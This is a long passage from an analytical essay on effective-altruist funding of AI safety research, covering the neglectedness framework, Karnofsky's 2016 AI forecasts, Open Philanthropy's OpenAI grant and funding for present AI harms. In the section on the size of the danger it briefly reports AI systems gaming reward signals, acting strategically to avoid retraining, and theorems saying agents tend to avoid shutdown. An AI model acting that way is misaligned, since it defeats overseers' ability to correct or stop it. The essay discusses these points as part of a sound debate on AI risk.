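The usual reply is that the separate factors can be easier to estimate than the good done per dollar. Hardly anyone could say how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety research. A grantmaker might find it easier to answer three narrower questions: how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it a doubling of the budget would solve, and how large the budget is. 80,000 Hours says it built the framework for subjects where direct estimates are extremely hard, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions.

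This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives neglectedness a smaller role than the funders' rhetoric does. Of the three questions, only the one about the budget can be answered from financial records. The effect of doubling that budget has to be forecast, and 80,000 Hours says this factor is typically the hardest to score and often has to settle it by judgement. It is also hard to make the forecast without imagining what the new money would buy, such as more researchers, more computing time or another institute, and that is already much of the work of estimating a grant's effect directly. If the guess about tractability is wrong by a factor of 50, a precise spending figure will not correct the error.

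The informal version of the framework can also count the same fact more than once. A problem that nobody works on can score well on neglectedness, on importance because it remains serious, and on tractability because nobody has taken the obvious first steps. All three scores may then rest on a single observation, even though they look like independent reasons to give. The numerical version helps because its users estimate what doubling the resources would do, rather than judging how promising the field feels.

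### Drawing a cause to suit the answer

The total spent on a cause depends on what counts as part of it, so an advocate can choose the definition that makes the cause look most neglected. Suppose that helping any poor person costs the same and does the same amount of good, and that one of them, P, currently gets no aid. If someone defines helping P as a separate cause, that cause receives no money and counts as completely neglected. The logarithmic formula then divides by zero and gives the next dollar infinite value, even though spending it on P would do only as much good as spending it on any other poor person.

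Defenders of the framework regard this as a harmless edge case. Price elasticities, which measure how much demand responds to a change in price, also break down at zero, but economists still find them useful. 80,000 Hours handles the case by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Cause P then scores very badly, because the benefit to one person is tiny compared with $1 million.

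The logarithmic model also shows when defining a cause more narrowly is harmless. If we divide a cause that receives $100 million into ten equal parts, each has a tenth of the money and a tenth of the k. The ratio k/r doesn't change, so every part looks as good as the whole. A different score for one part is justified if that part really differs from the others. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that malaria looks better than global health in general because it is an unusually promising part of it.

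An estimate of neglectedness is misleading when an advocate defines the problem broadly to judge its importance but narrowly to count the spending on it. 80,000 Hours insists on assessing the two together for this reason. An advocate for AI risk research might count every way in which advanced AI could cause a disaster, but only the budgets of organisations that call their work AI safety. This makes the field look more neglected than it is, because engineers who make systems more reliable for commercial reasons reduce some of the same dangers. (Which research belongs under which label is disputed.) 80,000 Hours does leave such indirect work out of its spending totals, but it compensates by lowering its estimate of tractability, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

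Measuring neglectedness across a whole field can also hide neglected solutions within it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, suggests counting the money behind particular solutions. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to grow food without sunlight, which could prevent mass starvation if smoke from a war darkened the sky. A donor who dismissed the whole subject as well funded would miss the food research. The same could happen with present harms. Even if AI ethics had many funders, few might pay for lawyers to represent people whose benefits an algorithm had wrongly stopped.

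A reader of the essay who worked in biotechnology cautioned that a start-up that detects molecules with an unusual technique has almost no competitors if one counts only firms using that technique, but a great many if one counts every firm selling tests. Customers want the test and may not care how it works. A niche inside a busy field may be empty because everyone else found a better way to do the same job, and a donor should find out whether this is why before treating the gap as an opportunity.

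### When the first dollars achieve nothing

Returns diminish when early money takes the best opportunities, but for some kinds of work early money achieves nothing. Suppose passing a law takes a $10 million campaign and the campaigners have $2 million. The next $7 million will change nothing, and the million after that will pass the law. A donor with $1 million should stay away because others have given too little for another $1 million to make a difference.

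In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Antonin Broi calls interventions "systemic" if their marginal returns increase once spending is large enough. He suspects that effective altruists would overlook a good one. They usually fund the easiest gains first, then the next easiest. A single donor who does this need not ask what several donors could do together, and has no reason to save for a more expensive project.

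In his example, two donors, Alice and Bob, each choose between an easy option and a systemic one that works only if both fund it. The numbers are the total good done.

| | Bob chooses systemic | Bob chooses easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses systemic** | 2 | 0.6 |
| **Alice chooses easy** | 0.6 | 1 |

The easy option has diminishing returns, since the first donor's money achieves 0.6 and the second's adds only 0.4. If Alice expects Bob to choose it, she should choose it too, because their total is then 1 instead of 0.6. But that is half of what they could have achieved together. Broi adds that easy gains can make the larger change more difficult. For example, when a charity provides a service that the state ought to provide, the people most likely to lobby the government may turn to the charity instead.

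Thresholds matter less when nobody knows where they are. Broi concedes that a donor then has to go by expected returns, which may diminish in the ordinary way. Suppose the law might cost anything up to $20 million to pass, with every figure equally likely. Each million then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, regardless of how much others have given. If the campaigners instead know only that the cost is between $1 million and $100 million, and think each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it, then each doubling of their budget adds about 15 percentage points, as in the logarithmic model.

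A donor who knows more about a problem than how neglected it is should use that knowledge. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the formula implied that the first million dollars would be extraordinarily valuable. But $2 million clearly would not vaccinate billions of people, so early money could help only by bringing in much more.

Some critics in the effective altruism movement think AI safety could have the same structure. If a powerful system with slightly wrong goals is as dangerous as one with very wrong goals, research that gets halfway to a solution is worth little until somebody completes it. Every necessary hour of work then counts equally, whether it comes early or late. This argument is weaker for some of the research that funders support. Protecting a model from theft, for example, is useful even if nobody finds a general way to control AI.

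Founding a field may also involve a threshold, because a handful of researchers without students, jobs or journals may disperse when their grants end. 80,000 Hours accepts that increasing returns might occur at very small scales, though it thinks they are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It also points out that the first work on a problem has the extra benefit of showing whether the problem is more solvable than people thought. This happened with AI, where Karnofsky changed his mind about tractability after talking to the few researchers then in the field.

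If a field does need a minimum size, neglect can be a reason for a large donor to fund it but a reason for a small donor not to. Open Philanthropy could fund fellowships and whole research centres at the same time, and keep funding them for years. A donor with $50,000 in 2016 could not have built a field alone, and would have needed some assurance that a larger funder would step in.

### Where direct estimates take over

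Advocates of neglectedness believe that returns diminish in crowded fields because other donors have already taken the best opportunities, but also that good causes remain neglected because those donors choose badly. These beliefs are in tension. Coefficient Giving says philanthropists tend to pick causes because of familiarity, emotional connection or recent events, and 80,000 Hours considers society's mechanisms for doing good far from efficient. If that is right, donors have probably left good opportunities in crowded fields too. Both beliefs can be partly true, but the more careless other donors are, the less we can infer from their total spending about what remains to be done.

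Neglectedness is still useful for deciding where to look, because nobody has time to investigate every problem and total spending is often the quickest thing to find out. 80,000 Hours gives two more reasons to use this sort of reasoning. People building up skills or savings have to guess which problems will need them years from now, and precise estimates are usually impractical even for today's opportunities. But it says that a detailed analysis of the costs and benefits of specific opportunities always supersedes the general argument. A donor who has done that analysis should follow it, even if that means funding an excellent project in a crowded field or leaving a neglected field that has nothing worth funding.

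For AI safety, a grantmaker doing a detailed analysis might start with what the existing researchers achieved last year and what it cost. The grantmaker could then estimate how much a second group of the same size would add, given that the first group probably took the best projects and hired the best people. The estimate would be rough, but a critic could examine the assumptions behind it, such as whether last year's results reduced any danger.

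The comparison with present harms is harder because the evidence is uneven. A legal charity can count the clients who got their benefits back and divide by its budget, but a group studying how to control future AI systems has no such figure. The rule that direct estimates take precedence doesn't cover cases where only one side has one. A funder who prefers the research because it is neglected is comparing total spending, multiplied by a guess at k, with the charity's record. Most of the disagreement will be about k, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much research can do to prevent it.

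## Whether neglect by others signals an opportunity or a bad bet

Any estimate of k is partly a guess, and other funders make guesses too. When nearly all of them spend little on a cause, a donor who rates it highly has to consider that they may know something the donor doesn't. In premise 3, the grantmakers rule this out for catastrophic AI risk by assuming that other funders stayed away for reasons unrelated to its importance. Some funders may have cared less about the results, and many may never have considered the cause, but others may have examined it and correctly concluded that the money would be wasted.

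### When low spending is bad news

A small change to the logarithmic model captures the problem. Suppose a donor estimates a cause's k at p, and its true value is p + u, where u is whatever the donor has missed. If the donor's estimates are good on the whole, u is zero on average, though it may be positive or negative for any one cause. If others spend r a year, the next dollar does (p + u)/r of good. The donor cannot observe u, so the best available forecast is

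expected good from the next dollar = (p + average u, given p and r) ÷ r

If other funders give at random, or for reasons unrelated to what their grants achieve, r does not help predict u. The average u is then zero, so the forecast is p/r and neglectedness works exactly as premise 2 requires.

Suppose other funders share the donor's values and know the true k of every cause. They move money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, until it does equal good in every cause they fund. If one of these causes then gets a hundredth as much money as another, its true k is also a hundredth as large, so the donor gains nothing by choosing it. A cause that gets no money is a worse choice, because even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

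Most real funders are partly informed. Suppose a donor thinks two causes have the same k, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $1 million. A donor who ignores other funders' judgement will think the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller cause. A donor who weights that judgement equally with their own, by taking the geometric mean of the two, will put the smaller cause's k at a tenth of the larger one's, which reduces its advantage to a factor of 10. A donor who defers completely will see no advantage. In general, the advantage is a factor of 100^(1 − w), where w is the weight given to other funders' judgement.

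Limiting premise 2 to causes of equal importance and tractability does not help, because the donor can match causes only on what they can observe, and they cannot observe u.

Low spending stops being a warning when the donor knows the reason for it and that reason is unrelated to u. For example, if other foundations spend little on a cause because they care less about future generations, their absence isn't evidence about whether the research would work, and neglect again counts fully in favor of funding it. The same applies if they have short planning horizons. It doesn't apply if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, because they may be right.

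### What the silence of AI researchers meant

Karnofsky was sceptical on this question for years. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalls finding AI risk fascinating when he first heard about it in 2007. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought he had found one. The institute expected advanced AI systems to be agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. He thought people could build them as tools, which supply information and leave the decision to a human.

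He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no interest in catastrophic AI risk, or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss it. In June 2014 he asked whether so little was being done because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because people were failing to act when action might help. He guessed that people were failing to act.

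Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead one of them, Stuart Russell, agreed that the problem was real, and friends in the field said that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, Karnofsky had concluded that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. No academic field was responsible for the question, so he could infer little from experts' silence.

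In the model's terms, he had decided that r was uninformative about u. Some evidence supports this. In early 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find critics. Of these, 25 agreed, and most did not seem to have spent much time on the question. However, a few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky expected to be highly sceptical declined, and their objections were the most worth hearing. Those who agreed were talking to a possible funder of their field, which may have made them polite.

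Karnofsky also treated researchers' silence inconsistently. He stopped counting their lack of interest in AI risk as evidence against it, yet he gave up his own objection about tools partly because he did not see AI researchers using it. If they had hardly thought about the subject, their failure to raise that objection is weak evidence against it. His better reason was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a reward, was advancing quickly, which suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

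The book's reception and Musk's $10 million gift helped persuade him, but they might also have persuaded other donors, and he worried that the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to believe in it. People who wait for reassurance often face this problem, because the reassurance usually consists of other people taking an interest.

### Speculative, or only speculative-sounding

Critics and funders agree that catastrophic AI risk struck most people as speculative, but they disagree about whether that was a good reason to ignore it. Critics told the *Washington Post* that the AI safety movement was unscientific and that its claims could sound closer to religion than research. If the critics are right, other funders stayed away because the work was weak. Levine thought it was at least partly because of how the subject sounded.

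The philosopher Huw Price, who founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, has an account of how that can happen. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which any scientist who examines a subject with a bad name with an open mind risks acquiring the bad name too. Respectable scientists therefore keep away, and those already in the trap cannot argue their way out because nobody will listen. Colleagues were slow to listen to Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who said that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers and later won a Nobel prize for showing it. When Price remarked in 2012 that some of the subjects the centre's founders wanted to study had a "flakey" reputation, Rees replied that this was why the project mattered.

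Price concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can take place near room temperature. He may be right that physicists shun the subject for poor reasons, but they would shun it whether or not cold fusion is real, so the example is little help to a funder deciding whether a neglected field is a good bet.

Likewise, if AI risk's reputation kept other funders away, their low spending is not evidence for or against the cause. The average u goes back to zero, and the donor has to judge the cause by p alone.

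Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, addresses how high p needs to be. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His crude standard is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He thinks we should accept no more risk than that from a technology that threatens the species. Dismissing the danger therefore requires much stronger grounds than raising it. Emergency rooms follow the same principle when they treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks.

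This is a good argument for investigating AI risk but a weaker one for paying for the research, because many subjects clear a low bar and a donor still has to choose among them. Price considers the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that his rule would give weight to any story, however improbable, with a terrible enough ending. He answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that many leading scientists in the field share the concern. That was a fair answer in 2023, but in 2016 far fewer leading scientists had spoken up, and the funders had to estimate the probability largely for themselves.

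Levine's comparison with pandemics has a similar weakness. People knew before COVID-19 that pandemics happen, even if they may have seemed theoretical. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the *Washington Post* article lists pandemics among the "familiar threats" in the class that Luby and Edwards began planning in 2018, with AI as the newer one. Other funders presumably neglected pandemics because no recent one had been bad enough to frighten them, a reason unrelated to the size of the danger. An AI catastrophe had no precedent, so a funder who avoided AI risk in 2016 may have had a better reason.

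The comparison also relies on a warning that came true. To estimate how often neglected and speculative dangers turn out to be real, one would need a list that also included all the warnings that did not come true.

### Where the 10 percent came from

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains why he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was only fairly confident of that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1 percent or more. His definition of transformative AI included AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.

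A survey of AI researchers supported Karnofsky's view. Asked when there would be a 10 percent chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the researchers gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he thought that most respondents had answered off the cuff and that those who engaged with such questions might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

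He relied more on long discussions with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Deep learning had recently transformed parts of the field. In one image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human. The three advisers, later joined by three other researchers, listed the important kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce and discussed how it might. The list was not clearly very long, and nothing on it obviously required decades of trial and error. Together, the group's opinions implied a chance of at least 10 percent.

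Some well-informed people disagreed. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so distant that he could not see how to work on it productively. Karnofsky accepted that Ng could be right about certain forms of AI, but could not find a systematic argument for Ng's view.

For 2016 this was a careful forecast. Karnofsky said what would have lowered it, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, and admitted that he might well have believed the overconfident forecasts of an earlier generation of AI researchers. Its weak point was its sources. The three advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he could not publish much of what he had learned in conversation. He acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber". A donor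 who sets aside the judgement of most other funders needs another basis for deciding, and Karnofsky relied heavily on a few people from his own circle.

The forecast also covers only the arrival of the technology. If transformative AI had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived (an invented figure), a 10 percent chance of arrival would make the chance of catastrophe 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. A 1 percent chance of arrival would make it 1 in 2,000. Both are far above Price's aviation standard, so the subject deserved investigation either way. But k is ten times smaller in the second case, and Karnofsky said that without the higher forecast he would probably still have funded the cause, though at a lower priority.

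### Doubts about the size of the danger

The invented 5 percent stands for the most disputed part of the case. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against one of the main reasons for thinking it is high. According to this reasoning, AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and sufficiently capable ones will take it from humanity. Philosophers call the idea that many different goals lead to the same means "instrumental convergence".

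Thorstad points out that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent can pursue some power without trying to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that AI systems would attempt this. More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

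People who expect a catastrophe reply that AI systems often learn goals their designers did not intend. In one experiment, a system that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none shows an error close to large enough to cause a catastrophe. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

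Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. They considered every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. Moving to a region with more states to choose from is the better choice in at least as many of these shufflings as moving to a region with fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so in this sense the agent does better to avoid it under most goals.

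Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what a shuffled version of them would favour. The theorem also has an odd consequence if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more states than anywhere else, so by the same reasoning most agents would tend to go there and stay. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

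The objection to the theorem is convincing. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model may give the right answer when asked and still act differently while carrying out a task. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, note that AI systems have already exploited flaws in their reward signals and behaved strategically to avoid retraining. This behavior falls far short of overthrowing humanity, and it is fair to ask for an argument that one could lead to the other. But Thorstad's criticism does not address the danger that people will misuse AI, which was also part of Karnofsky's case.

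Thorstad wants a strong argument for such a strong claim, while Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who would dismiss it. A donor does not need to settle who is right, because dividing a budget requires only a probability. A donor persuaded by Thorstad might lower the 5 percent to 1 percent. If k falls in proportion, a cause with a hundredfold advantage from neglect would still have a twentyfold advantage.

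### What later events can show

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 2016 forecast had felt very bold, but that some of their organisation's early views now seemed "accurate or even conservative in retrospect". They had good grounds for this, since AI agents could do some computer tasks without supervision, and spending on AI data centres had passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. The median forecast among users of the forecasting website Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive in June 2033.

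A single outcome is a poor test of such a forecast, though. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance will have done ten times better than someone who gave it 1 percent, but worse than someone who said 50 percent without thinking. If it does not arrive, the first two will have given that outcome 90 and 99 percent, so the result will hardly distinguish between them.

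Fast progress also leaves much of the case for the grants untested, because it shows that the technology came early but not that it is dangerous. If no catastrophe happens, the research may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent.

AI researchers' responses once they examined the subject are better evidence about premise 3. If they had been silent because they knew of a decisive objection, somebody would probably have raised it when AI risk became famous. Instead, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, turned to working on safety. Other major figures still reject the concern, so the question is not settled, but the earlier silence now looks more like inattention than knowledge of a decisive objection. The funders had some influence on this shift, since they had spent years training researchers and promoting the subject.

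Funders who believe in a cause can also misjudge it. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. In 2025 it told potential donors that they could "correct our blind spots". If other donors can see what Coefficient misses, those who stayed away in 2016 may also have seen a problem that it missed.

### The OpenAI grant

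In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. It was Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant up to then, and OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing AI research in general. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the institute that October.

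Open Philanthropy (2017) described a grant to OpenAI, which already had significant revenue from elsewhere. That revenue made Open Philanthropy comfortable with the size of the grant. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected that, if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks.

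The $1 billion that Campos and Schiff count as founding donations to OpenAI was a commitment, and most of it never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The $90 million presumably includes Open Philanthropy's grant, which would then be roughly a fifth of all donations.

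Even with this correction, OpenAI was far better funded than the institutes that studied catastrophic risk, so it was not a neglected recipient. One could argue that safety was neglected inside OpenAI and that a board seat could change this. That is a reasonable case for the grant, but it depends on a forecast of what Karnofsky could achieve on the board, and low spending on AI safety elsewhere does little to support it.

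It also matters what OpenAI would have done without the money. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, one commenter had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. This commenter saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up. More probably it would have raised its next round sooner, or its first backers would have given more. (OpenAI announced a profit-making arm in March 2019.)

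Another commenter thought $30 million could have mattered, and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 percent chance of producing a model that impresses investors. If OpenAI had no other money, a $30 million grant would give it a 26 percent chance of success (1 − 0.99^30). If it could already afford 100 draws, the grant would raise its chance from 63 to 73 percent. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, replied that investors there had put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, without waiting for one great result.

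Defenders of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI face a dilemma. If OpenAI badly needed the money, the grant helped speed up a technology that worried the funder, but if OpenAI hardly needed it, it is unclear why the money would have bought any influence. One participant recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join and would not have minded a refusal. In that case, a smaller grant might have secured the same board seat.

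Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important. It is much harder to establish whether Karnofsky's presence on the board made OpenAI any safer, as the commenter who had talked to him conceded.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose opinions informed the 2016 forecast, so he had helped convince the funder that transformative AI might come soon, and he worked for the organisation that received its largest grant on the subject. The disclosure allowed outsiders to take this into account, and the grant may still have been a good one. But premise 3 requires a donor to trust their own estimate over the behaviour of nearly every other funder, which is harder to justify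 when some of the people behind the estimate work for the grantee.

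## Whose neglect counts, and whether present harms were neglected too

Premise 4 is that present harms received, or could expect to receive, more funding from others than catastrophic risk did. A funder can be right about the danger of advanced AI and still have no grounds for this premise. Karnofsky's only support for it in 2016 was a remark about automation. Better figures alone would not settle the question, because two people with the same accounts can reach opposite answers if they count different funders or classify the same research differently.

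### Which funders to count

The neglectedness premise concerns how much money "others" give to a field. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked at catastrophic AI risk in 2016, it counted everyone's money but its own. A donor considering the field now would also count money from Coefficient, the largest of the other funders. A field can therefore look neglected to its main funder long after it has stopped looking neglected to anyone else. Coefficient should count its own grants too, since its next dollar adds to them.

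A count of foundation money alone will tend to make present harms look more neglected than they are, because much of the work on them probably happens in governments, companies and universities. A count limited to other major philanthropists, the group that Open Philanthropy's 2018 policy emphasised, leaves out the science agency that pays for research on fair algorithms, the bank that checks its loan model because the law forbids discrimination, and the law professor whose salary covers writing a book on surveillance. Little of this work would appear in a list of AI grants.

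Company spending is the hardest to assess because companies seldom publish budgets for their ethics teams. Outsiders mostly hear about the teams when they shrink. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

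Critics would discount what companies spend on present harms even if they knew the amount. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after leaving Google because she wanted a place for research free from the influence of big technology companies, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). If a company can stop research whose results it dislikes, a dollar spent there is worth less than a dollar spent at an independent organization. The same discount applies to what AI companies spend on catastrophic risk.

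### Where robustness research belongs

Some research is relevant to both present harms and catastrophic risks. Robustness research tries to keep a model reliable when its inputs change or when someone is trying to make it fail. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model gets from its input to its output. Totals for "AI safety" spending differ greatly depending on whether they include such work.

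The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, however large or small the harm. They find that in practice many researchers and organisations reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and so treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field or outside it.

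Harding and Kirk-Giannini first argue that the narrow definition does not fit what safety researchers do. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods do not depend on the size of the harm. A language model's hate speech and its instructions for making bombs both come from the text it learned from. To count such experiments as work on catastrophic risk, a researcher has to add that the lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that added this claim would qualify under the narrow definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect only people who already accept that definition to add the claim.

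Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that a broader definition would prevent more harm. They imagine one research community that ranks projects by how much harm of any kind each would prevent, and another that considers only catastrophic harm. The second would pass over some good projects without looking at them. In the first, they argue, work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it deserved to, though they doubt that it does.

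This comparison partly assumes its conclusion, because a community that ranks projects correctly will do well, but a broader definition does not ensure correct ranking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, so a broad field might shift towards it. A funder could reasonably keep a separate budget for catastrophic risk to guard against that. Their point about shared methods is stronger, and it makes any comparison of the two fields' budgets unstable.

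Suppose, with invented figures, that $30 million a year goes to research that bears only on catastrophic risk, $30 million to research that bears only on present harms, and $60 million to robustness and interpretability.

| How to count the shared $60 million | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| All as safety research | $90 million | $30 million |
| All as ethics research | $30 million | $90 million |
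| Half to each | $60 million | $60 million |
| In full under both | $90 million | $90 million |

Present harms receive more money than catastrophic risk only if all the shared money counts as ethics research. In that case, if k were the same for both causes, the next dollar would do three times as much good on catastrophic risk as on present harms. If the shared money counted as safety research instead, the next dollar would do three times as much good on present harms.

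Counting shared money in full under both causes fits the logarithmic model best, because money that reduces a harm makes the next dollar spent on that harm less useful, whatever the grant is called. The shared money then adds the same amount to both totals, so premise 4 depends on how the money spent only on catastrophic risk compares with the money spent only on present harms. This is still approximate, since a method for inspecting models may help a great deal with one kind of harm and hardly at all with the other.

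A funder who adopted the broad definition would still pass over some work on present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on who holds power over AI and by what right. They also exclude much of the work on justice for people whom AI systems have harmed. One example is algorithmic recourse, which gives people an explanation of a decision that went against them and possibly a way to challenge it. Recourse may help a rejected borrower without making the system less harmful to the next applicant.

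### What the funding record contains

No reliable total exists for spending on research on present harms in any year. Only a few announcements and accounts are public, and some of them overlap.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon jointly funded research on fairness in AI, with awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Each intended to provide about $10 million over the three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In the 2022 round, NSF offered up to $9.5 million to 13 university projects. One was about risk scores in the juvenile justice system, and another was about reliable machine translation, which might eventually help refugees whose asylum testimony computers mistranslate. Others, such as a project on fair auctions and pricing, were further from the harms that critics usually describe.

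NSF has since archived the programme. Adding up its awards from NSF's list gives too low a total, because the budgets there leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains.

DAIR started in December 2021 as a project of another nonprofit, with $3.7 million from funders that included the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. In the year to June 2025 it took in $7.1 million and spent $1.7 million, according to a tax filing that the data site Siviq reproduces. That income is probably not typical, because this was DAIR's first year operating as a separate organisation and donors may have paid for several years at once.

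At that rate of spending, the $36 million that Redwood Research received from Coefficient would fund DAIR for about 21 years. Comparing two organisations proves little about their fields, but it does show that the best-known critic of catastrophic-risk funding runs an institute that is small by the standards of the field she criticises.

The foundations' joint pledges are much larger. On 1 November 2023, the Ford Foundation announced that ten philanthropies were contributing more than $200 million to reducing AI's harms and promoting responsible use and innovation. The ten also included the MacArthur Foundation, Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations (Cino and Perkins, 2023, *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation*). To turn the pledge into a yearly figure, one would need to know how many years it covers, how much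 of it the foundations had already budgeted, and how much went to promoting innovation.

In October 2025 ten foundations formed a coalition, Humanity AI, and committed $500 million over five years. Six of the ten had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums may count some grants twice. The MacArthur Foundation lists the coalition's five priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. These cover both of Gebru's examples, with automated lending decisions under security and the protection of artists' work under culture.

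It is unclear how much of the $500 million will pay for research. Part of it goes through a pooled fund and part through the members' own grants. The pooled fund's first round came to just over $18 million, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, the climate and government, each received $500,000. So did a centre that supports journalists and a group that uses art and technology to explore collective memory. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss AI.

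The round also included $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, work and culture. The call does not cover the security priority, so a project on biased lending would have to qualify under education, work or culture.

Labels can mislead even more than this. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits through its People-First AI Fund. Most of the emphasis is on how AI can strengthen the nonprofits' own work, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), but the name could belong to a fund for reducing AI's harms. Anyone who totals grants for "AI in the public interest" would probably include it.

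None of these sums can show that premise 4 held in 2016, because the earliest dates from 2020. The study of fair and accountable algorithms was also young, and the conference that became its main venue published its first proceedings in 2018. Karnofsky may have been right that present harms were getting more attention from others, but both fields were small.

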